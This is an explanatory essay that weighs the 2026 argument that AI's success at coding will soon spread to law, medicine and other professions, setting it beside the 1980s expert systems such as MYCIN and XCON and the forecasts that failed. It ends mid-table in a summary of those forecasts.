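# Extrapolating from AI's success at coding to other professions, and the record of earlier forecasts of this kind

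## The inference from coding to other professions

AI systems became good at writing software before they became good at most other professional work. Extrapolation from coding is the inference that other professions will follow the same course as software development after a short delay. It starts from a narrow success, meaning strong performance on one family of tasks, which does not by itself show how well a system does on others. People reasoned the same way in the 1980s, when expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, did well in a few fields. Many of the forecasts drawn from that success failed.

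The best-known recent statement of the inference is Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening". Shumer, who runs the AI writing-software company OthersideAI, published it on his blog on 9 February 2026. After he shared it on X, it drew more than 80 million views within days, according to *Something Big Is Happening — But Not What You Think* (Losey, 2026).

Shumer's evidence about coding is his own experience at work. In *Something big is happening in AI — and most people will be blindsided*, the shortened version of his essay that Fortune printed on 11 February, Shumer (2026) wrote: "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and returns to a finished product. While he is away, the system writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through its buttons and revises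 it. A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding the system and editing its work.

Shumer then predicted that everyone else would soon have the same experience, and he named law, finance, medicine, accounting, consulting, writing, design, analysis and customer service. He reported that the people building the systems expect this in "one to five years", and some of them in less. The early end of that range is February 2027. Shumer's original text adds, "I think 'less' is more likely." Fortune's version omits that line, but Kahn (2026) quotes it in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*.

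The essay offers less support for its claims about fields outside software. Shumer gives a detailed first-hand account of programming, but for other fields he offers one second-hand report, about the managing partner of a large law firm who spends hours a day with AI and compares it to having a team of associates on call. Otherwise he relies on a general argument that AI substitutes for cognitive work of every kind and "gets better at everything simultaneously". He allows that licensing, regulation, personal trust and physical presence will slow AI's effect on some jobs, but only for a time.

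The systems he described are coding agents, AI systems that write, run, test and correct software over many steps with little human direction. *A.I. Isn't Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet* (Metz, 2026) gives a more measured account from the same weeks. In January 2026 the programmer Perry Metzger and a partner used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build an online word processor in two days. Metzger estimated that writing it by hand would have taken them at least two months. He also said that he had to watch the system closely and devise ways of testing its code. As of late 2026, coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

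### The four steps

Getting from a programmer's good week to fewer lawyers takes four claims:

1. AI does coding well.
2. Coding is typical of professional work.
3. Other fields follow soon.
4. Ability then changes jobs.

In *Will AI replace coders*, Vredenburgh and Wong (2026) think the popular argument contains two unsupported inferences, one from coding jobs to jobs in general and the other from what a model can do to its effect on work.

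The claim about coding is true if agents produce software that people can depend on, including the large systems that run businesses. It is false if they succeed only at small apps or if their code has faults that surface later. Metz contrasts software that serves billions of people with the apps that many people with no training had built using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, such as one for organising their laundry.

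Whether other professions will follow coding depends on why AI succeeded at coding first, and Shumer and Kahn explain this differently. In Shumer's account, as Kahn reports it, AI companies worked on coding first because software that writes software helps them build the next models, and similar gains reach other fields later, sometimes after about a year. If that is the full explanation, law should see similar gains once the companies turn to it. Kahn's own explanation is that computers can test code automatically, while most professional work has no such test. If he is right, the companies' effort won't be enough for law to catch up until someone finds a way to judge legal work. The two accounts differ less in practice, because AI companies may in time be able to pay for some of the missing tests. Kahn notes that they already pay millions to firms such as Mercor, which recruits lawyers,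 doctors and accountants to assess AI output. How far this can supply the missing tests is an open question.

The prediction that AI will soon do in other professions what it has done in coding could be wrong even if coding is a typical field, because coding could still be ten years ahead of the rest. The prediction can't be shown to be false unless it includes a date and a standard. Shumer gives a date, but his standard, AI that "does my job better than I do", is loose because a job includes many different tasks.

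A task is one piece of work, such as checking a confidentiality agreement for unusual clauses. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person holds. A company's lawyer, for example, also negotiates, advises managers and is responsible for that advice. A profession is a group of such jobs with shared rules and training. Forecasts can differ greatly depending on which of these they count. Sean Welsh, a consultant and programmer, gives an example in Quillette's *Keep Calm and Adapt*. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Three years later Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn treated each occupation as a mixture of tasks, many of which machines could not take over, and estimated 9%.

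An AI system that can do a task to an acceptable standard may still go unused, and using it eliminates jobs only if employers then want fewer people. A commentary from the think tank AEI distinguishes software that drafts a good brief from a law firm that has reorganised itself to do without most of its lawyers. A bank may leave a capable system unused because it cannot safely give the system access to its records. Employment may also rise with heavy use, if cheaper work leads customers to order more of it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, made a similar prediction for software in an interview with the newsletter Platformer, saying that a new profession of "builders" would emerge and that more jobs would be created than destroyed. A job can also get worse without disappearing. Vredenburgh and Wong describe coders who feared becoming "babysitters" for AI, approving work they had not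 written.

The argument for the strong conclusion, that AI will soon change professional jobs as it has changed programming, needs all four claims. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would give all four together about a 41% chance. The conclusion could still be true if one of the claims were false. AI could come to do most contract work because companies trained it on contracts, with its success at coding contributing little.

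No single kind of evidence covers every step of this inference. Historical cases show how often earlier narrow successes spread, and what prevented the others from spreading. Scored forecasts show whether forecasters tend to expect progress too early or too late. Experiments on human judgement can test whether people who see an AI system succeed at one task overrate it on the next. Training experiments can isolate transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, let researchers compare ability in coding with ability elsewhere. Only records of use, output and employment show whether that ability is being used in workplaces and affecting jobs.

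### The first replies

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, answered Shumer on 12 February. Kahn had written a book predicting that AI would massively transform knowledge work by 2029, and he still thought so, but he disagreed with Shumer about the pace and about whether whole processes would run without people. Bad code fails to compile or fails its tests, but "there are no compilers for law", Kahn wrote, and no unit tests for a treatment plan. A firm that cannot check the output automatically has to keep people reviewing it, and reviewers grow careless as errors become rare. He also observed that the keenest supporters of automation were developers who worked alone or at young AI companies, with no old systems to connect and few compliance rules to satisfy.

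This objection is strong against taking people out of the process altogether, but weaker against using AI to draft work that a lawyer reads anyway. Partners have always delegated to junior associates and checked the results by reading them, without anything like a compiler. Kahn accepts this, since he expects AI to remain an assistant in many fields. An assistant that saved enough hours could still reduce the number of juniors a firm hires.

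Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science and a prominent critic of large language models, disputed Shumer's account of coding itself. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he objected that Shumer gave no data for the claim that agents build complex apps without errors. Shumer had also cited a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Marcus pointed out that METR counts a length as reached when the model succeeds half the time, and that the tasks are all coding tasks. He also cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once replaced a set of correct sound recordings in her app with subtly wrong ones.

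Marcus was writing about the models of early 2026, and agents have improved since, so his complaint about reliability is somewhat weaker now. His complaint about coverage still holds, because a measure built from software tasks, however fast it rises, cannot show how well AI does in law or medicine.

Quillette's reviewer, Welsh, took a middle position that proved common. He uses coding agents at work and thinks they are excellent, although he had not managed to reproduce Shumer's experience of leaving for four hours and returning to a perfect app. "I accept Shumer's observations, I dispute his inferences", he wrote. He argues that software suits AI because its inputs and outputs are text and feedback is immediate, while law and medicine belong to physical, social and legal systems in which someone must be accountable for the result. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening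 in AI, but that's the only thing*, likewise accepted that AI can do complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed but rejected the rest of Shumer's essay as irresponsible.

Others thought Shumer was broadly right. The newsletter writer Trey Causey (2026) told readers that if they read only one piece, it should be Shumer's, and set the recommendation beside a METR graph, which again tracked software tasks. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, more favorable than most critics, called the essay "a pretty good overview" but a little too alarmist in *Love It If We Made It*. He thought disruption within two years was probable for coding but unlikely for many other jobs. Most of these readers, whether or not they agreed with Shumer, thought something had changed in programming. They disagreed about whether programming is a guide to anything else, and in February neither side had much evidence on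 that question beyond argument and anecdote.

### The share falls of February 2026

Investors had acted on the inference a week before Shumer published. On 30 January Anthropic announced 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* reports that one of them reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted confidentiality agreements. On 3 February shares fell in three companies that sell information and analysis to lawyers. Thomson Reuters fell by 16%, RELX by 14% and Wolters Kluwer by 13%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. It was Thomson Reuters' largest one-day drop on record.

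The product alone does not explain a fall of that size. Ford and Reinicke (2026) reported in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* that few saw the legal tool as a game-changer yet. Investors took a four-paragraph announcement seriously because Anthropic's coding tools had changed software development over the previous year. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, suggested which fields could be next: "tomorrow it might be sales or marketing or finance."

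Software companies also fell, and their total losses were far larger. The S&P 500 software and services index lost nearly 13% in five sessions, according to Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026), in a week when the S&P 500 as a whole reached a record high. Singh and Ahmed reported that the index had shed about $1 trillion from 28 January to 5 February, but that period began two days before Anthropic announced the plug-ins. The decline had started even earlier. Tiger Brokers' *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI* (2026) puts the index's loss since its October peak at about $2 trillion, with half of it in the latest two weeks.

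These figures reflected two different fears. One was that coding agents would undercut software companies, for instance by letting customers build what they now buy. Struta (2026) attributed the sell-off in software to worries of this kind about new coding tools. This fear depends only on AI coding well and on a view about how companies buy software. Mark Murphy of J.P. Morgan disputed that view, telling Reuters that it was an "illogical leap" to go from such plug-ins to every company writing and maintaining replacements for its most important systems. The other fear was that AI would do to legal research and review what it had done to programming. This second fear extrapolates from coding to another profession, so the falls at the three legal publishers are a better measure of such extrapolation than the trillion dollars.

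The selling then spread to other industries. On 12 February the S&P 500 dropped 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that seemed likely to lose from AI, Fortune (2026) reported, and within days Evans (2026) described a "scare trade" in real estate services. Some prices had partly recovered by then. RELX gained 5.2% and Wolters Kluwer 3.5% on 5 February, according to The Star's *US software stocks stabilize after bruising selloff on AI disruption fears* (2026), but Thomson Reuters fell again the same day. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), Thomson Reuters later put its loss in the initial sell-off at more than 30%, a figure that must cover more than the one record day. RELX later reported improving growth, but its shares were still 35% below their level a year earlier, according to Euronext data.

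Share prices reflect what investors expect, and in early February investors expected far more damage than the businesses had yet suffered. Ford and Reinicke noted that ServiceNow and Salesforce, two of the largest software makers, had neither missed their earnings figures nor told investors that they were losing customers because of AI. Shumer nonetheless mentioned the lost trillion alongside his forecast, as a sign of what was coming. But the investors who sold shares in legal publishers were also extrapolating from AI's success in coding, so their selling did not independently support his forecast.

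## Expert systems: how they worked and where they succeeded

The best-known expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s included DENDRAL in chemistry, MYCIN in medicine and, in computer manufacturing, R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) renamed XCON. How much anyone could infer about other fields from their success depends on how the programs worked and how their builders chose the tasks.

### Rules and the engine that applies them

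An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds what specialists told the builders, mostly as rules that pair conditions with a conclusion or an action. The inference engine is a general program that finds and applies the rules that fit the case. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, calls this separation a key aspect of the design. It let builders change a rule without rewriting the engine, and it let them reuse the engine. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, MYCIN's builders removed its medical rules and kept the rest as Emycin, a shell that people could fill with rules from another field. In principle, then, moving from medicine to another profession required only writing new rules.

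The engine can work in two directions. Forward chaining runs from the facts to a conclusion. The program keeps the facts of the case in a working memory. It compares the rules with this memory, picks one whose conditions hold, and carries out that rule's action. This changes the memory, so different rules fit when the program repeats the cycle. The program stops when no rule fits.

R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built to configure DEC's VAX computers, worked this way. It checked that an order was complete and worked out where each part should go. McDermott's *The Formative Years* gives one of its rules, which applies while the program is placing circuit boards. If the next board connects a group of terminals and has no panel space yet, and a suitable rack has enough free slots for it, the program turns to checking the panel space. When several rules fit, R1 favoured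 the one with the most specific conditions, so that an exception overrode the general case. An order typically took about 1,000 steps, and the rules were usually specific enough that R1 did not have to undo a placement.

Backward chaining starts from a question and looks for facts that would answer it. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, might start with the question of which organism was causing an infection. The engine finds the rules that could identify the organism and checks their conditions. If a condition is unknown, the engine looks for other rules that would establish it, and if there are none, it prompts the doctor for the answer.

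Take a simplified example. A laboratory has grown bacteria from a patient's blood, and one candidate is *Bacteroides*, a group of bacteria that live in the gut. Two rules bear on it:

- If the organism is rod-shaped, stains Gram-negative and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*.
- If the organism came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, there is evidence of strength 0.5 that it is *Bacteroides*.

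The laboratory report satisfies the first rule. No report gives the point of entry, so the engine searches for a rule that would establish it, perhaps one about recent abdominal surgery, and asks the doctor whether the patient has had any. If the answer satisfies the second rule, the engine has two pieces of evidence to combine.

The strengths are certainty factors, numbers between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that specialists supply from judgement. For two supporting rules the combined value is

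0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below full certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't change the result, and supporting evidence can never push the total above 1. The engine can also account for uncertainty in a rule's condition. If the evidence for entry through the gut has a certainty of 0.8, the second rule contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total falls from 0.8 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76.

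The value of 0.8 was not derived from counts of patients, so it does not mean that eight in ten such patients have *Bacteroides*. The formula also treats the two rules as separate evidence, so if both depended on the same finding, the program would count it twice.

### DENDRAL and MYCIN

DENDRAL came first. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, developed it with the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg to work out the structure of a compound from its chemical formula and its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records their masses, and a chemist reasons back from the fragments to the molecule. This is hard because the same atoms can join in many ways. A simple hydrocarbon with 10 carbon atoms has 75 possible structures, and one with 20 has 366,319. DENDRAL generated structures that fitted the formula and tested them against the spectrum,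 using chemists' knowledge of how molecules break to keep the search manageable.

DENDRAL's designers wrote much of this knowledge directly into the program. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that this was practical because the knowledge needed to interpret spectra changes little. R1's maintainers later found that DEC's product range was less stable.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN more formally, comparing its treatment of meningitis with that of doctors. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs based on the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription.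 Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

The judges found MYCIN's choice of drugs acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them reached 62.5%. The resident scored 45% and the student 30%. In all ten cases, MYCIN's drugs would have covered the organism that turned out to be responsible. The hospital's doctors also covered it every time, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

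These results show that MYCIN was about as good as the Stanford specialists at this task. They are weak evidence that it was better, since it led the best of them by two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. The differences among the ten prescribers were larger than chance would readily explain, but that comparison includes the student. Blinding rules out bias by the judges for or against the computer. The scores also show that specialists often disagreed. In one of the three cases where a majority of judges did not approve MYCIN's recommendation, it had recommended penicillin for meningococcal meningitis, as had four of the eight judges.

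### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

Unlike MYCIN, which succeeded in a study, R1 succeeded in a factory at DEC. Customers chose the options for their VAX computers from a long list, so most systems, which had about 90 components each, were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked the orders by hand and drew up the layouts. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional programs.

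McDermott had a prototype of about 250 rules by April 1979, after roughly three months' work, and it could handle simple orders. He guessed it held half the knowledge it needed, but by September it had grown to 750 rules, with twice as many for special situations as for the basic task. DEC then ran R1 on its 50 most recent orders, and six experts checked the results. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them at a finer level of detail than the human editors worked out. Checking took about eight hours for the first order, two for the second and one for each of the others.

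R1 went into regular use in January 1980, with a former technical editor checking its diagrams. Between May and December the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, which upset people at DEC who had expected R1 to soon get at least 90% right. The reports overstate R1's own failings, since two of the five roughly equal groups into which McDermott sorted the causes were faulty input and confusion by the person reporting. Without those two groups, R1's rules or parts database were at fault in roughly a quarter of orders, close to the 12 mistakes in 50 found in the trial.

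By 1986 XCON was much better. Bobrow and his co-authors reported that it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders, with more accurate results and less delay. That figure may be the share of orders the program could handle rather than the share it got right. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of lecture notes, gives an accuracy of 95–98% and a total of 80,000 orders by the same year.

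The savings figures come mainly from DEC or have no stated origin. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year without saying who had made the estimate. According to Communications of the ACM, DEC claimed more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system together. Bobrow and colleagues had heard that XCON repaid its development cost, which included more than 50 person-years of work, every few months. A large saving is plausible, since a missing part could hold up a machine and customers paid only once it was running. It is harder to say how much of the saving was due to XCON, because DEC, which made the estimate, was proud of the program and sold computers to AI researchers.

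The technical editors did not disappear. According to Bobrow's account, they produced more and spent their time on the interesting orders, while XCON handled the repetitive ones.

### What the successful tasks had in common

In each case the builders could list what an answer might contain. A chemical formula fixes which atoms a molecule contains. In May 1979 the VAX-11/780 had 420 supported components, and building a complete database of them took three months. MYCIN chose among known organisms and drugs, and it covered only blood infections and meningitis.

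Experts also broadly agreed on what counted as a good answer. Chemists could compare DENDRAL's structures with compounds they already understood, and technicians would discover that a cable was missing from one of R1's VAX orders when they tried to assemble it. Assembly exposed R1's errors somewhat as a compiler exposes a coding agent's, although more slowly. Agreement was weakest in medicine, so Yu's team had to ask eight specialists for their opinions instead of marking prescriptions right or wrong.

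Experts who did the task regularly were also available and willing to spend time explaining it. In their 1986 review, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik turned such conditions into advice on choosing projects. They recommended tasks that took an expert an hour or two and came up often enough to supply test cases. They advised against problems that required common sense, an understanding of English or insight into people's intentions. They had turned down a request for a system to design device controllers because every controller was different.

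This was sensible engineering advice, but it means that the successes came from tasks chosen to suit expert systems. They gave little information about tasks that careful builders would have refused. Much of a lawyer's or manager's daily work would have failed the test about English and intentions.

The choice of task was partly luck. McDermott and DEC nearly began with the PDP-11, an older family of computers that had more than ten times as many components and looser constraints on how they fitted together. McDermott wrote that the two configuration tasks were "essentially identical" in the abstract, but he thought DEC would probably never have adopted R1 if he had started with the PDP-11. The system did later handle the PDP-11, after years of additions.

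### The cost of keeping XCON up to date

Early on, McDermott thought that rules made a program easy to extend, because each one stated when it applied. There were already signs of trouble. When his team rewrote R1 in 1980 they cut it from 750 rules to about 500, partly by removing redundancy that had built up in a single year. By 1987, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, described XCON as performing satisfactorily but becoming steadily harder to change. Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The account he gave in *R1 And Beyond* helps to fill in how the rule base grew:

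| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1983–84 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The jump in the last year may partly reflect different ways of counting, but the growth is still large. Adding new rules was only part of the work. According to Soloway and colleagues, about half the rules changed each year, which comes to about 60 a week for a base of 6,200. DEC kept bringing out new products, and XCON could not handle a product until someone had written the rules for it.

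Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, who built a rival kind of system at AT&T, noted in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993) that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. DEC divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise, and it developed a new rule language, RIME, for XCON's successor. It also had to train people. Polit describes a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship that DEC set up after finding that its engineers could not simply take over a system built at a university. By 1989, 59 technical staff looked after DEC's internal expert systems. DEC could justify the expense because it configured thousands of costly machines. A smaller company might have spent more on keeping a similar program current than it saved by using it.

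### From the test to the clinic

MYCIN did well in its trial but never went into routine clinical use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had described it as operating in a research setting and needing more evaluation before doctors could rely on it. Three years later, Yu and colleagues still listed its acceptability to physicians, its effect on patients, its cost and its legal implications as open questions. Their ten cases could not settle these questions because the program received a finished summary of each patient, whereas on a ward someone has to examine the patient, decide which findings matter and type them in. Senator argues that medical expert systems save doctors little by automating diagnosis, because it is a small part of their job.

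INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, was much broader, covering more than 500 diseases across internal medicine with a profile of findings for each. Its developers, Miller, Pople and Myers, tested it on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as teaching exercises, and reported the results in the same journal in 1982. Of the 43 confirmed diagnoses in those cases, INTERNIST-1 made 25 correctly, compared with 28 for the clinicians who had treated the patients and 35 for the experts who discussed the cases for the journal.

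The program's developers concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use, although this result was close to that of the treating clinicians on hard cases and a forecaster could easily have read it as near success. The program could not reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms had appeared, it sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong disease, and it could not explain its conclusions. The developers could not fix these faults just by adding more diseases, because the faults lay in how the program represented illness.

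### Brittleness

A system is brittle if it fails sharply at or beyond the edge of the cases it was built for. A junior doctor facing an unfamiliar disease can fall back on general knowledge of the body or ask for help. MYCIN's rules connected findings with infections and drugs, but it had no model of how a disease harms a patient. The rules in systems of this type also did not usually include the limits of their own validity.

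In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described presenting MYCIN with a case of cholera. The program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died first, because cholera kills through loss of fluid. McCarthy added that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea, so MYCIN's advice was tolerable if a doctor was using it but dangerous without one. The program's high score on meningitis cases did not reveal this danger, because all of those cases were within its field.

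### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Getting specialists' knowledge into rules was expensive and difficult, a problem that the systems' builders called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, wrote some rules, ran them on test cases and took the mistakes back to the expert. Feigenbaum held that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions. DEC's experience with R1 suggests that a few hundred rules could produce an impressive demonstration, but that most of the work still remained.

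Experts often could not state what they knew until they saw a program get something wrong. McDermott recalled that DEC's experts swore, wrongly, that they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the configuration task. Experts also differed from one another. The oil-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements from boreholes, and its developers learned late in the project that the specialist behind the first set of rules worked very differently from several others.

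The anthropologist Diana Forsythe thought that the difficulty lay partly with the engineers. From 1986 she spent several years observing laboratories that built expert systems, and published her findings in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). She found that knowledge engineers treated knowledge as something explicit in an expert's head, which they could extract and write down as rules. This approach tended to leave out what experts did but couldn't describe, and what they worked out with colleagues. Engineers who ran into trouble blamed the experts for being inarticulate and seldom questioned the method. Forsythe noticed that they described their own jobs just as narrowly, counting writing code as real work and leaving out the meetings and correspondence that took up much of the day.

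She closely observed only a small number of laboratories, so her evidence cannot show how common the habit was across the industry. Some practitioners recognized the problem. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik advised builders to watch experts solve problems, because what people do differs from what they say they do.

R1 had already had a problem of this kind. It was built partly to add parts that customers had forgotten to order, but in July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made it less helpful. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and the factory would assemble what it could and contact the customer, who might want the leftover parts as spares. Because R1 added the missing parts itself, its diagrams showed a machine that the customer had not yet agreed to buy. The complaint shocked McDermott, coming six months after the factories had begun using the program, but the correction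 took less than a month of work and about 50 rules.

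## What was forecast from expert systems, and what happened

Most people who heard about XCON in the 1980s heard that it was a success. According to Communications of the ACM, almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems said that XCON had cut months from the delivery time of VAX computers. Forecasters drew conclusions about professional work in general from this story and those of DENDRAL and MYCIN.

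### The forecasts of 1983 to 1988

The best-known forecast came from Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped to develop DENDRAL, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Their book *The Fifth Generation* appeared in 1983, and they made the same case in a magazine article of the same name (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984). They wrote that the intelligent computers Japan was planning would raise the productivity of knowledge workers, professionals as much as billing clerks, "by orders of magnitude", which read literally means a hundredfold or more. They expected the effects in the 1990s and thought Japan might have an unequivocal advantage by the middle of that decade.

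Their evidence was that some programs already reasoned, in a limited sense, as well as the people who had instructed them. Otherwise they argued largely by analogy, writing that AI was where the car had been in 1890, hand-built and awkward, and that the Japanese meant to improve and mass-produce it. But a car of 1890 could go wherever there was a road, while MYCIN could advise on only two kinds of infection, and making more copies would not have extended it to others.

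Feigenbaum also had money at stake. He had co-founded two companies that sold AI software, as Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, noted in his 1983 review of the book for The New York Review of Books. Feigenbaum was also campaigning for a large public programme in his own field.

The Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project in October 1981. It planned to spend about $450 million over ten years and expected industry to match or double that. The project aimed to build computers for the 1990s that could converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions. These computers would have many processors working at once and use logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules from which the machine draws inferences.

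In 1983 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress that it would have direct military uses. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved, and they chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. Their extrapolation was bolder than Feigenbaum and McCorduck's because it treated most of the science as finished.

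Business forecasters were vaguer. INPUT (1985), a market-research firm, titled a section of one report "AI Market Exploding". In another report that year, INPUT recalled Ada Lovelace's remark that people first overrate a new computing technology and then undervalue it. The firm was certain that expert systems would go through this cycle but could not tell which stage they had reached.

In *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), Feigenbaum, McCorduck and H. Penny Nii described expert systems at more than twenty companies. The jacket called the book a "road map to the future of business", and a reviewer for the Los Angeles Times (1988) thought it left little doubt that AI was dramatically changing how some major corporations worked. One of the companies, Du Pont, had over 200 small systems, some of which had taken about a month to build. Their estimated return was $10 million over four years,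 or about $50,000 per system. Such cases showed that expert systems could pay for themselves, but not how often they did, because the book was a collection of successes.

### What the national programmes delivered

Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project built parallel machines for logic programming, as John McCarthy had expected. In his 1983 review of the book *The Fifth Generation* for Reason, he called this part of the project straightforward engineering. He doubted the grander goals because they required common-sense reasoning, which needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT, the project's institute in Tokyo, he asked who was working on common sense and was told "no-one".

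Japan's Fifth Generation project closed in March 1993 without producing the planned computers that could converse and make decisions. The New York Times (1992) had already run the headline *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation*, though its article credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. The computer scientist Philip Treleaven was more favourable in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. He thought the most valuable part was drawing up the plan, because it brought Japan's leading experts together and gave industry a shared view of the future.

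Lack of money may explain some of the shortfall. The government had announced $450 million, which was about ¥99 billion at the 1981 rate of roughly 220 yen to the dollar. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total investment as ¥54.15 billion, so in yen the project may have received little more than half of what was announced. In dollars the total was $416.54 million, which looks close to the original plan because the yen had risen sharply. A full budget would have paid for more than the 100 or so young engineers the project employed, but it is much less clear that it would have led to the discoveries McCarthy thought were missing.

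DARPA's speech recognition research progressed well, but other projects disappointed, and budget cuts reduced the effort. The agency abandoned its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987 and later shifted its computing research towards high-performance numerical work. Even so, the research DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab became an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

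Both programmes were more wrong about the date and the method than about the goal. Computers that converse and interpret speech and pictures arrived decades later, so someone who had called the Japanese goals impossible in 1983 would also have been wrong. These computers learned from data instead of following rules that people had written. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* traces the early part of this change in speech recognition, where IBM researchers trained statistical models on large collections of text and did better than with linguists' rules.

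### The market and the slow spread of the systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, reports that a predicted $4 billion market for expert systems proved smaller by an order of magnitude, or roughly $400 million. Sales figures for this industry are unreliable, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold shortfall. In its review of 1989, for example, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* described its own method as "less than scientific"; it relied partly on asking vendors about their own sales.

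Some forecasters stayed optimistic after the first losses. *Expert systems—the second wave* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), written for the London research firm Ovum, reported that the four leading American software start-ups had all lost money and cut staff. It still forecast that a distinct expert-systems sector would grow by more than 30% a year well into the 1990s, a rate that would nearly quadruple it in five years.

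The Ovum team had evidence for its forecast. It contacted 29 banks at the leading edge of the technology and found working systems in 19. Of the 12 systems it studied in depth, at least seven had started within the past year. A French bank, Banque Hervet, had cut the time it took to decide on a small-business loan from ten days to an hour and a half. The same researchers had found in 1987 that many financial systems described as operational were still on trial, so they were not simply repeating vendors' claims. But leading banks were a poor guide to ordinary companies, and sales slumped. The team was right, though, that expert systems would "creep gradually" into ordinary data processing.

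In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) still reported that expert systems made professional work ten to several hundred times faster, but he described industry's response as "cautious, slow". He compared the technology to a caged tiger and asked whether the cause of its slow spread was a hidden flaw in the technology or some special difficulty in moving it into companies.

Part of the answer may be the difference between a task and a job. Suppose a program makes one task *k* times faster, and that task takes up a share *s* of a professional's working time. Output per hour is then multiplied by

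1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If a task takes 10% of a professional's day and becomes 100 times faster, overall productivity rises by about 11%. Making the task instantaneous would add almost nothing more. A program would have to cover at least 90% of the job to make a professional ten times as productive, and at least 99% for a hundredfold gain. Feigenbaum's reports of huge speed-ups could therefore be accurate even though his forecast for professionals was far too high. Senator's remark about doctors and diagnosis rests on the same arithmetic.

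| Forecast or goal | Due | Grounds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project (1981): computers that converse, understand pictures, learn and decide | 1990s | Logic programming on parallel machines | Engineers built the machines; the abilities came decades later by other methods |
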